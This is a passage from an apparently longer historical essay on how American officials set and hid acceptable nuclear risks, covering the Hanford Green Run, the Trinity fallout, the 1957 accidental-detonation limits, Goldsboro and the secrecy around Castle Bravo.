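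Scrubbers that catch 90 per cent can cut releases only tenfold, and releases had already fallen more than three-hundredfold between October 1945 and late 1947, so new equipment explains only the last part of the improvement. New knowledge explains some of it too. In 1946 Hanford's staff began checking the thyroids of farm animals, without telling the farmers why, and ACHRE lists a better understanding of how iodine got into food among the causes of the decline. But nobody there yet understood the route through milk, and managers had known since 1944 how to cut releases by waiting for the iodine to decay. They became willing to wait once plutonium seemed less urgent.

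The written limits on radiation doses also tightened after the war. During the war the project followed a guideline of 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) a day for workers, which American radiologists had adopted in the 1930s. For someone working six days a week with a month's holiday, this came to almost 30 rem a year. By about 1949 the national committee whose advice the AEC followed was recommending about 15 rem a year for workers and a tenth of that for the public, according to *Examples of Post World War II Radiation Releases at U.S. Nuclear Sites* (1993), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's investigative agency.

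### The Green Run

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. A filter that Jack Healy had set up on a mountain near Hanford caught some of the debris. The Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. It had tried to detect Hanford that way in March, but its aircraft lost the trail within two miles because the plant's emissions had fallen so low. On 25 October, a month after President Truman announced the Soviet test, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the plant, agreed to raise Hanford's emissions for one night.

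The operators switched off the scrubbers. By the decay formula, fuel cooled for 16 days held at least 600 times as much iodine as fuel cooled for the usual 90 days or more. Healy, who drew up the plans, said in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995) that he had meant the fuel to cool for 20 days and learned of the change only later. Cooling it for four fewer days would raise the release by about 40 per cent. The test report recorded about 7,800 curies, nearly double the forecast of 4,000, so something else in the calculation was also wrong. A later recalculation that GAO cites put the release at about 11,000 curies. Even the lower figure equals more than two years of releases at the rate of late 1947.

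The plan called for no rain, a light wind from the west or southwest, and a temperature inversion (a layer of warm air over cold air) to keep the gas off the ground. Late autumn at Hanford is foggy, and the historian Michele Gerber says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* that military officials waited two or three weeks for a clear day. Healy had already postponed the run for several nights and worried that the iodine would decay too far to be useful. At about 10 p.m. on 2 December, he told the operators to start. Around two the next morning, the air went still, and then the wind reversed and carried the gas over Richland, Pasco and Kennewick.

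Healy recalled no pressure from the Air Force, but two officials responsible for the test gave GAO conflicting accounts. One said the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable. The other said the AEC had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force had made the decision, which would mean the Air Force overruled the people in charge of safety. If Healy is right, he went ahead on a reasonable forecast from one of the meteorologists, and the weather turned only after the run had begun.

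Healy could not return to his office for two weeks because people kept tracking in iodine on their shoes and setting off the radiation counters. ACHRE reports that contamination reached 400 times Hanford's limit on plants and about 80 times the limit in animals' thyroids. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* gives 600 times the limit for plants in Kennewick. These limits were for permanent contamination, and iodine decays, so a brief excess was less harmful than the ratios suggest. Still, a reading of 400 times the limit would take about ten weeks to fall to the limit through decay alone.

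Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible" in his report for December. But he added that his divisions "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests" because the contamination had come close to significant levels and had strayed far from the weather forecast. He does not seem to have objected beforehand. Healy could not remember Parker opposing the release, but thought he would have fought it if he had known about the milk.

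ACHRE estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 cancers among about 30,000 exposed people, so it probably caused none. For the routine releases of 1945 to 1947, ACHRE expected about 1.6 thyroid cancers in a group of 3,200 people. The plant's ordinary work in those years put its neighbours at far greater risk than the deliberate experiment did. The National Park Service blames the Green Run for long-term illness among many people downwind, a claim that goes well beyond ACHRE's figures. But Hanford dose estimates depend on reconstructing weather, pasture and diets decades later, and the National Research Council found flaws in the government's reconstruction. The Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center followed people exposed as children and reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses did not have more thyroid disease.

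The planners had no way of knowing that the harm would be so small. Healy said that if he had understood how iodine passes from air to grass to cow, "the Green Run would never have taken place." Ignorance is therefore part of the explanation, and accepting a danger without understanding it is different from accepting it knowingly. But an AEC working group had argued in 1948 that ignorance was a reason to release nothing. *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994), a staff draft for the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments that does not represent the committee's final findings, reported no sign that anyone who was not promoting the test had reviewed the plans.

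The Green Run seems to have yielded little intelligence, so *q* in the break-even formula was small. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium factories relied on Hanford's routine surveys and mentioned the Green Run only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument. The planners may have had good reason to expect more, since the Soviet bomb was real and a planning memorandum called detection of chimney gases "of great importance".

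The alarm of 1949 led to an exception at Hanford but did not bring back the wartime routine. The Army's tests of radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, received more outside scrutiny. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army spread about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over part of the Utah desert in 65 tests, many of them during the Korean War. A panel of outside experts reviewed the danger to civilians. Its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was enthusiastic about the weapons, but he had objected to tantalum because it takes 117 days to lose half its radioactivity, and had proposed a form of gold that takes less than three. The Army used tantalum anyway, and the panel approved the tests after surveys showed that the contaminated area was small.

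### Los Alamos and the first test

At Los Alamos, one doctor judged similar risks in war and peace. From September 1944 the laboratory tested bomb components by blowing up highly radioactive lanthanum inside them, and the chemists who prepared the lanthanum developed changes in their blood. Louis Hempelmann, head of the laboratory's health division, wrote that October that the project had run this risk "knowingly and willingly", because the work seemed to require it. In August 1946 he called the chemists' exposures "excessive" and recommended stopping until the laboratory had replacements for every member of the team. The laboratory suspended the tests, reviewed whether it still needed them and resumed in December.

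This looks like a change in tolerance, though two more years of exposure could also have alarmed him. ACHRE thinks chemicals may have caused the blood changes, because the recorded radiation doses were too low to explain them. The laboratory was slower to protect people outside it. It began systematic weather forecasting for these tests only in 1949, after it had run more than 120.

The written limits themselves loosened for the Trinity test of July 1945, when the doctors set limits for a single emergency. They allowed test staff 5 roentgens, about 5 rem for this kind of radiation, or 50 days of a plant worker's allowance. They would evacuate nearby residents, including ranchers who had not agreed to take part, only if the expected dose reached tens of roentgens over two weeks. A plant worker's allowance for the same period was 1.4 roentgens.

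Thunderstorms delayed the test by an hour and a half that morning. The leaders did not want to wait longer, because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The cloud drifted northeast and dropped heavy fallout on a canyon about 20 miles away that the monitors believed was empty. The next day they found a family living nearby. Cattle in the area developed burns and patches of white hair. The army evacuated nobody and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded.

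Five days after the Trinity test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told General Groves that the fallout had been a serious danger over a wide strip of land. He recommended that any repeat take place where nobody lived within 150 miles. The next tests, in 1946 and 1948, were on Pacific atolls, whose inhabitants the Navy moved. On 16 December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman declared a national emergency, and two days later he approved a test site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas. Officials also had practical reasons, since Pacific tests were slow and expensive. But Warren had based his advice on measured fallout, and the government set it aside within six years. This is stronger evidence for the effect of emergency framing than the Green Run, because the government knew about the hazard and accepted it for more than a decade of tests.

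The deaths of two Los Alamos physicists fit the claim much less well. Both men were doing criticality experiments, which bring a piece of plutonium close to the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the laboratory's rules. He was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it when he dropped the last brick onto the stack and set off a burst of radiation. He died on 15 September.

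On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core to a colleague who was to take over his work. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium, another neutron reflector, over the plutonium, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, exposing Slotin and seven other people in the room to radiation. Slotin died nine days later.

Slotin died in peacetime, so haste against an enemy cannot explain his death. It explains Daghlian's only if wartime habits lasted a week longer than the war. The laboratory had two other criticality accidents in 1945, both during the fighting, and neither killed anyone. There were too few accidents for their dates to prove much, but the dates do not suggest that peace made the experimenters careful. Slotin had done the experiment by hand many times, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead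 within a year if he went on. Familiarity and pride in his skill explain his behaviour better than fear of a rival does. The risk also fell on the experimenter and on colleagues who knew what he was doing, unlike the people in Richland, who did not know there was a risk. After Slotin's death the laboratory banned assembly by hand and had its staff run the experiments by remote control from a quarter of a mile away.

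## How large a risk of accidental nuclear explosion was written down as acceptable?

The written limits at Hanford and Los Alamos were for radiation doses. In the mid-1950s American officers began to write limits on the risk of an accidental detonation, a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered. Weapons engineers called this a "premature", and a large one could destroy a city.

Changes in weapon design made the problem more pressing. Early bomber crews kept the bomb's nuclear core in a separate container and inserted it shortly before use, so a bomb that burned or crashed without its core could not cause a nuclear explosion. Later "sealed-pit" weapons held the core permanently inside (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). They were easier to maintain and could go on missiles, where nobody could insert a core in flight, but only switches and similar devices kept stray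 electricity from firing them.

### A limit taken from floods and earthquakes

The fullest surviving set of limits is in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, a secret 1957 report by officers of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military body that helped the services store and handle nuclear weapons. The officers relied on the Sandia Corporation, which engineered the weapons' electrical parts, for estimates of how often components failed. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In a covering note, the officers explained that they were issuing it to stimulate ideas and that their commander had not approved its conclusions. The limits were therefore ones the officers thought defensible, rather than ones the government had adopted.

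The 1957 report based its accident rates on a study that the Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments had completed in 1955, the only one found that might offer a logical basis. The Federation of American Scientists says no copy of that study appears to be available, so outsiders know its method only through the 1957 report's summary. The Army's researchers took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and calculated, from the deaths and property damage, how large a nuclear explosion would have done as much harm as each. They then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. They inferred that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. They set the wartime limit at roughly the disaster rate and the peacetime limit at about a tenth of it.

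The table shows their peacetime limits and the chance of ten years without an accident at each limit and at ten times that rate. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

| Yield of the weapon | Peacetime limit, accidents per year | Same limit as odds | No accident in ten years, peacetime limit | No accident in ten years, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
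| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 1 in 20,000 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 1 in 3,300 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 1 in 500 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 1 in 125 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The ten-year figures follow from the annual ones. If accidents happen at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). For weapons of 1–10 kilotons in peacetime, *r* is 0.008, so the chance of no accident in ten years is *e*^(−0.08), or 0.92. At the wartime rate of about 0.08 a year, that chance falls to *e*^(−0.8), or 0.45, which makes an accidental explosion more likely than not.

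Each size of weapon had its own limit. Together the six peacetime limits allowed about 0.06 accidental explosions a year, or one every 17 years, most of them from the smallest weapons. Ten times that rate would be one every 20 months. The 1957 officers thought the peacetime limit for weapons under one kiloton was too loose and proposed a stricter one.

### Wartime limits for weapons on peacetime alert

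The officers doubted that the wartime limits would be much use in a full-scale war. They reasoned that enemy action would do so much damage that accidents would matter little, and that the right limit was whatever did not hamper operations. But they suggested applying the wartime rate to weapons on alert in peacetime, since the services were starting to keep some weapons loaded on aircraft or standing on launchers. The officers did not expect the services to give up any more reliability for safety, and wrote that if the nation was to keep the ability to retaliate, "it must accept some degree of risk".

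The United States was at peace, but it treated the standing threat of a Soviet attack as an emergency that justified raising the acceptable accident rate tenfold for weapons that were more likely to have an accident than those in storage.

The officers calculated that the wartime rate left a 0.47 chance of ten years without an accident for weapons of 1–10 kilotons, and almost no chance for the smallest weapons. They judged both figures too low, so they tightened the limit for weapons under 10 kilotons to a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident for each weapon over its time in the stockpile. This raised the figures to 0.78 and 0.95 respectively, which still left about a one-in-five chance of an accidental explosion of 1–10 kilotons within ten years. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* repeats Schlosser's statement that the study gave a 100 per cent chance of an atomic bomb on an aircraft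 going off within a decade. That figure fits only the study's result for the smallest weapons, which the officers rejected.

For a larger weapon, they proposed a lifetime limit of 1 in 10 million in storage and 1 in 50,000 on alert, which is 200 times looser. The gap comes partly from the tenfold higher rate and partly from their assumption that only a tenth of the weapons would be on alert, so each could carry more of the total risk. They were stricter than the designers in counting human error, which most existing weapon specifications left out. They had little but "educated guesses" to go on, and assumed that failing components would cause about a tenth as many accidents as people would.

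### What one explosion was supposed to cost

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to reconstruct the arithmetic behind the peacetime limits in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. Hellman credits the report to Sandia, though officers wrote it. The area a bomb devastates grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful devastates about 4.6 times the area. The limits fall by roughly that factor from one weapon size to the next, so they seem designed to allow the same expected harm each year from every size.

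Hellman then compared the limit with the death toll from natural disasters, which killed about 500 Americans a year in more recent decades. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year was supposed to match that toll, one explosion of more than 10 megatons would have to kill 50 million people (500 × 100,000), about a third of the population. Hellman called the figure ridiculously high and suspected sloppy work.

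The comparison leaves out the 1957 report's statement that the peacetime limits were about a tenth of the disaster rate. Neither Hellman nor the officers made the following calculation. If the peacetime allowance was 50 deaths a year instead of 500, an explosion at the top of the table would kill 50 × 100,000, or 5 million people. That is still very high for a bomb falling at a random place in the United States, but not obviously absurd for one falling on New York.

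Even 5 million depends on Hellman's assumption that the researchers matched total deaths. They worked from a curve showing how often disasters of each size happened, but no American flood, storm or earthquake of that half-century killed close to a million people. The limits at the top of the table were the strictest and covered the weapons that could do the most harm. They must therefore rest on extending the curve far beyond the data, with less evidence than the other limits had.

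Using natural disasters as the standard for acceptable risk was itself a problem. The officers pointed out that people treat floods as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame an accidental nuclear explosion on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. They worried that the public might then force cuts in the weapons programme. They also warned that an enemy might attack to exploit the confusion, or that American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Floods have never led to such attacks, and the comparison with natural disasters did not account for that risk.

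The omission could be large. Suppose one accident in a hundred started a war that killed 100 million people. Each accident would then add a million expected deaths to those from the explosion. At the peacetime limit for weapons of 1–10 kilotons, that would come to 8,000 expected deaths a year, many times the toll of natural disasters. The officers would then have left most of *C* in the break-even formula out of their calculation. Hellman applied the same standard to nuclear war and found that a war killing 100 million Americans would be acceptable only once in 200,000 years. Most people he asked guessed that deterrence would fail in something like a hundred years.

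### Locks, sensors and the rush after Sputnik

Safety standards tightened in some respects as the arsenals grew, which suggests that the Cold War did not simply wear them down. In the memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless it had been through the conditions of a real attack. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons assigned to support NATO.

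William Stevens, an engineer who worked on these devices, describes both pressures in his history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). (S2C stands for safety, security and use control.) In the mid-1950s, the engineer Del Olson found a fault in a safety switch, and a Sandia vice president made clear to him that a delay to fix it was unacceptable. Olson's team still corrected the fault in time.

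After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Stevens's group had seven months to develop a warhead for America's first long-range missiles. They dropped a safety switch from the design because they thought the circuits could not fire without signals that would come only in flight. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group concluded that anybody with knowledge of the circuits, a little equipment and a little time could detonate the warhead, and proposed relying on guards. Robert Peurifoy, who led the electrical work, immediately added switches that would close only when they sensed the motion of flight. The Army objected that these might stop the warhead from working, so the engineers altered them to respond to the launch instead of the re-entry. By August 1959 the Air Force had received kits to modify its warheads.

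Engineers in a hurry removed a safeguard, then added a better one during the same race. They could add it because the Air Force group reviewing the design was not responsible for delivering it. The Army never accepted the need for the new switches, and some Air Force officers took offence when Sandia staff called the switches "goofproofers", according to the National Security Archive (2022).

### Goldsboro

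On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs as it broke up. Five of the eight crew survived. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the break-up pulled out one bomb's safety pins, its parachute opened and the arming sequence began, as it would have over a target. One switch, still at "safe", kept that bomb from exploding. It also reports that the other bomb fell without its parachute, which kept it from completing the sequence. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but damaged the contacts needed for detonation.

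Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Weaver reports that investigators had found this type of switch already on in other weapons in flight, because of short circuits or human error. Stevens adds that a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the crash was already in the supply system, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. The Air Force took all bombs of that type off alert only after the crash, and kept them off until it had installed the modification.

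The 1957 report offers a way to judge the danger, and it would have counted these bombs as on alert. For a weapon of that size, the 1955 peacetime limit was 1 in 20,000 a year, and the wartime limit was about 1 in 2,000. If one such crash happened every ten years, and the last switch was on in one crash out of a hundred, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, which is twenty times the peacetime limit and twice the wartime one. Nobody knows the true figure, but the risk could have exceeded the wartime limit even with a fairly reliable switch.

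### One in a billion

By the late 1960s a typical weapon specification allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation from component failure, without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, chairman of the committee through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that if it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry about a one-in-a-hundred chance of at least one detonation. According to Stevens, this was clearly unacceptable to anyone in authority. In consultation with Sandia engineers, Walske worked backwards from a tolerable national risk to a limit of one in a billion per weapon, or about one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile.

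Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set two standards, both for failures of the weapon's own components before launch or release:

- in normal storage and operation, including alert, no more than one chance in a billion over the weapon's lifetime;
- in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, no more than one chance in a million per accident.

The 1957 officers had proposed 1 in 500,000 for component failure in a large weapon on alert, so Walske's first limit was 2,000 times stricter. When he set the new limits, the United States was fighting in Vietnam and still in an arms race with the Soviet Union. The limits are strong evidence that a long rivalry does not always loosen standards.

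The reasons for the change were mixed. Wolfgang presents the criteria as a response to accidents, above all the B-52 crashes near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, which both scattered radioactive material. Stevens dates the discussions to 1967, before Thule, and gives most weight to political calculations. Bombers also mattered less to the rivalry by then. The Air Force cut back its airborne alert after Palomares, because the flights were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets, and ended it after Thule. In the formula's terms, *q* had fallen, so someone weighing real benefits should have tolerated less risk.

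Walske wrote that, based on informal discussions with the laboratories, he did not expect the new limits to add to development time or cost. They applied to new weapons, and improving the old ones took much longer. In the mid-1970s, Sandia reviewers identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, but the Pentagon did not accept their recommendations, even in principle, until 1979. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney finally barred bombers on peacetime alert from carrying a missile whose warhead safety engineers had questioned. When a newer bomb with improved safety devices reached Europe, the Air Force bypassed one of the devices on fighters standing alert because those aircraft could not send its unlocking signal in flight. The military could therefore have a stricter written limit and still be willing to accept more risk in the field.

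Engineers also could not check the numbers directly. Wolfgang notes that to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, they would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever build. Instead they put two independent safeguards in series, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, and multiplied the two rates. The multiplication is valid only if one accident cannot defeat both safeguards, and at Goldsboro the break-up of a single bomber had defeated several. When Sandia's safety group burned and crushed circuit boards after 1968, they found that melting boards could create unplanned electrical paths. They redesigned the weapons so that certain essential parts would fail in a fire before the barriers protecting the detonators did.

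### A limit for civilian reactors

The risk analyst Chauncey Starr judged nuclear power by the same measure the Army used. Khlaaf and Myers West, who argue that AI companies are now discarding thresholds of this kind, quote his proposals. Starr proposed that no one should face a risk of death from nuclear power above about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accepted. He also proposed that designers should aim for about a hundredth of the smallest risk people face from natural hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West inconsistently give this target as both 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million a year.

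Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, explained the wide gap between the two limits as a margin for uncertainty. Engineers can only estimate a reactor's risk by calculation. If they design for the lower limit, their estimate can be a thousand times too low and the reactor will still be within the upper one. Neither the 1955 limits nor Walske's had such a margin, although a weapon's safety also depended on calculations that nobody could test.

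Starr's limits are weaker evidence that standards can tighten during a race than Walske's letter is. Power stations were not part of the arsenal, and Starr was writing two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which had given the industry its own reasons to be careful.

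## Why were dangers hidden, and from whom?

The 1957 limits on accidental nuclear explosions were secret, so people who lived under the bombers' flight paths could not dispute them. Studies of how American weapons could fail might have helped an enemy, which is an ordinary reason to classify them. But AEC officials also classified medical research because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and they recorded that reason in writing.

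### The plutonium injections

In the spring of 1945, urine tests suggested that some workers at Los Alamos were close to the safety limit for plutonium in the body. That limit rested on animal studies, and the project's health physicists wanted to know what the metal did in people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected it into 18 hospital patients in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and California. Mark Goodman, who worked on ACHRE's staff, writes that most apparently didn't know they were experimental subjects. Even those who may have known could not learn what was in the syringe, because plutonium was secret. The researchers described many of the patients as "hopelessly sick" or "terminal", but several lived for decades. ACHRE found no evidence that the plutonium made any of them ill.

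Plutonium's existence was no longer secret after the war. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the bomb project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* reports that an AEC declassification officer refused in February 1947, objecting to the report's "coldly scientific manner" and to its failure to state that the patients had agreed. The officer thought they probably had, but warned that without documents the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit". On 31 March the AEC stamped the report "Restricted". That July, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago asked again, adding that the heads of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing it. The AEC still refused, saying that the injections had not been meant as treatment.

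Scientists were therefore divided over publication. Friedell and the Argonne division heads favoured it, while Andrew Dowdy of Rochester wanted advance notice of any release to protect a colleague from "any possible legal entanglements". Wright Langham of Los Alamos, who helped compile the full results in 1950, asked for limited circulation and got it. Plutonium safety procedures across the industry drew on his data, yet the public could not obtain the report until 1971.

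### Consent rules that few researchers saw

In April 1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, required that experiments on patients offer some hope of benefit and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In a memorandum dated 17 April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC wanted officials to withhold any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such work as secret. The Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, printed the key passage when ACHRE released the memorandum.

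Together, the two instructions meant that consent rules intended to protect patients did more to protect the AEC from them. The AEC used the rules to decide which old experiments it could declassify. It could release those that had met the rules, but it kept secret those that had broken them, including all seventeen plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters. Meanwhile, ACHRE found that the AEC circulated the rules very little among its own researchers.

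The fear of lawsuits soon spread beyond experiments. Officials in the AEC's public relations and insurance branches were still reviewing medical papers before release in April 1949. In 1948 the insurance branch worried that one report might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees. Albert Holland, a medical adviser, had proposed in September 1947 to classify all documents with information on known public health hazards, according to the notes to ACHRE's chapter on secrecy. Some researchers thought the rules absurd. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, protested that his disputed chapter contained no human experimentation unless measuring a man's height counted.

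This policy affected people who were still in danger. The Deseret News reports that officials tried to suppress a study showing that the exposure limits for government workers had been too lax, because they feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees." Government doctors also failed to tell workers at Oak Ridge that radiation had probably caused their illnesses.

No emergency prompted this secrecy. In 1947 the United States was at peace and had the world's only atomic bombs. It still had its wartime system for classifying documents, and the rules already allowed officials to classify documents to protect the government's "prestige", as ACHRE notes. Officials then used the system to keep an agency out of court.

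ACHRE allows that some officials may have sincerely equated hostile public opinion with a danger to national security, since an angry public might have stopped work that they believed the country needed. If so, they were still thinking in terms of an emergency after the war had ended. But this reasoning could justify hiding any embarrassing fact, and especially the worst ones, because those would do the most to weaken support for a weapons programme.

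### Hanford's neighbours

During the war DuPont, which then ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation. General Groves refused, saying that it "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project." He had a real secret to keep, but the refusal left the workers less prepared for an accident than DuPont wanted.

The motives were more mixed when Hanford's staff began to test farm animals for radioactive iodine in 1946. ACHRE's *What We Now Know* reproduces the recollections of Karl Herde, the biologist who did the work. Two security agents, whom he called the best "straight faced 'liars'" he had known, introduced him to farmers as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be trying out an instrument that could measure an animal's health from outside its body, and when the owner looked away, he held the probe against the animal's thyroid. Herde later explained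 that he was disguised because news of iodine across the region would have had a "tremendous public relations impact", and because other radioactive substances in the animals might have been of military significance.

By 1954 military secrecy and fear of bad publicity were hard to separate as reasons for hiding the danger. Herbert Parker, who had pressed after the war for longer cooling of the fuel, warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to public fishing. He and others saw that a closure would be bad publicity, and they feared that figures on the river's contamination would let an outsider work out how much plutonium the plant was making. Hanford published no figures and gave no warning about the fish until many years later. A warning without figures would have protected both the anglers and the production secret, so military secrecy can't explain the whole silence.

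The Army hid its tests of radiological weapons in Utah from people living near the proving ground, and the tests remained secret until 1994. Goodman, who studied these releases for ACHRE, concluded that the secrecy was mainly meant to avoid public alarm and found no sign of a national security motive. Secrecy was easier to justify for the Green Run, which was an intelligence exercise.

### What the AEC knew about Castle Bravo

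The largest dispute over concealment followed Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954 whose yield the designers had underestimated. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited atolls east of Bikini and on the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *From a Tropical Paradise to a Nuclear Hell*, the Navy had not moved the islanders beforehand because it judged the danger slight and had a tight budget.

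| Place | People exposed | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 islanders | 175 |
| Ailinginae | 18 islanders | 69 |
| Rongerik | 28 American service personnel | 78 |
| Utirik | 157 islanders | 14 |
| *Lucky Dragon* | 23 fishermen | 290 |

American civil defence planners expected about 100 roentgens to cause nausea and vomiting in some people, and about 400 to kill half of those exposed. In about two days, the islanders on Rongelap received more than eleven times the yearly dose limit then recommended for radiation workers. The task force did not evacuate them until 3 March.

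Officials knew within days that some islanders had fallen ill. On 5 March the AEC's information director circulated a statement to use if reporters asked questions. Salisbury's *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (1954) admitted to headaches and nausea among the people from Rongelap and said that doctors had not finished their diagnosis. The AEC's 11 March announcement left this out. It described the tests as "routine" and said of the evacuees that "there were no burns. All were reported well."

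Rongelap's people began to develop skin lesions and hair loss about two weeks after the Castle Bravo test. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss visited them in March and told the press the following week, on 31 March, that they had appeared to him "well and happy" (*Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, 1954). He blamed the fishermen's lesions on chemicals in the coral dust and thought their boat must have been well inside the danger area. The boat had been 14 miles outside it, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), which adds that the Navy had drawn the area to keep out spies, not to protect health.

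The news got out because the boat returned to the port of Yaizu on 14 March, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. The fishermen's doctors wanted to know what the ash contained, but the Americans refused to tell them for security reasons. *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019) describes how about a dozen chemists at Tokyo University worked day and night on samples scraped from the boat and identified 27 radioactive substances within a month. Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, so the results reached the press, and the American refusal had protected very little while delaying the doctors.

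In May the AEC's medical staff concluded in a report that it would be "unwise to assume at this point" that all the fishermen would recover. The AEC gave the report to its congressional oversight committee but asked the members to keep it quiet. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

### Did officials believe their own reassurances?

Strauss also said that the only contaminated fish were those in the *Lucky Dragon*'s hold, and that any radioactivity in the sea would become undetectable within 500 miles. A week earlier another boat, the *Koei Maru*, had docked with a highly radioactive catch, though it had been hundreds of miles from Bikini on the day of the test. In May the Japanese government sent a research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, to investigate. Its scientists found contaminated air, water and marine life up to 500 kilometres beyond the American warning area. They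 also worked out why tuna were affected. Plankton took up the radioactive material, small fish ate the plankton and large fish ate the small ones, so the radioactivity became concentrated instead of dispersing.

Leonard (2011), in *The 1954 Shunkotsu Maru Expedition and American Atomic Secrecy*, disputes some historians' belief that the Americans knew this and tried to stop the voyage. He shows that the AEC's commissioners voted to send their own scientists on the ship, even though Merril Eisenbud, the AEC's safety chief, had just told them he was now certain that some contamination had spread beyond the *Lucky Dragon*'s catch. The Americans dropped out only after the schedule changed. When Eisenbud saw the raw data that November, he asked for an American survey, which an agency intent on a cover-up would be unlikely to carry out. The survey ran from February to May 1955 and found widespread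 contamination, at levels the AEC considered harmless.

Leonard's evidence about the voyage is good, but it does not clear the AEC of misleading the public. In the second half of 1954, American officials were still writing to worried citizens that the Japanese survey had shown many of the rumours of extensive contamination to be "entirely without foundation". That July, when a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo for the time being. Okuaki, drawing on the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, argues that the AEC had too little data to know whether the sea was safe and declared it safe anyway for political reasons, which seems the better explanation. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a similar explanation in an article republished by the Pacific Media Centre, attributing the errors partly to honest ignorance and partly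 to a wish to look in control.

### Eleven months without a map

Bravo's danger to Americans was easier to measure. The AEC had readings from 25 points on five atolls, and a 1954 model projected the fallout onto the north-eastern United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). If an enemy dropped such a bomb near the ground, people far beyond the blast would need shelter. Strauss described fallout in general terms that March but did not say how large an area it could make deadly.

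By December the AEC had a full statement ready. Its head, Strauss, told President Eisenhower that the best answer to leaks and alarm was to "put the full facts forward with frankness" (Strauss, 1954). The chief obstacle at this stage was diplomatic. The secretary of state wanted to wait until negotiations with NATO had finished, and Strauss agreed.

Val Peterson, the head of federal civil defence, complained in letters to Strauss that state and local officials had no basis for planning. Although the data had existed for nearly a year, he wrote, the government had "done nothing to advise the American people". McCool's *Note by the Secretary* (1955) reproduces the letters.

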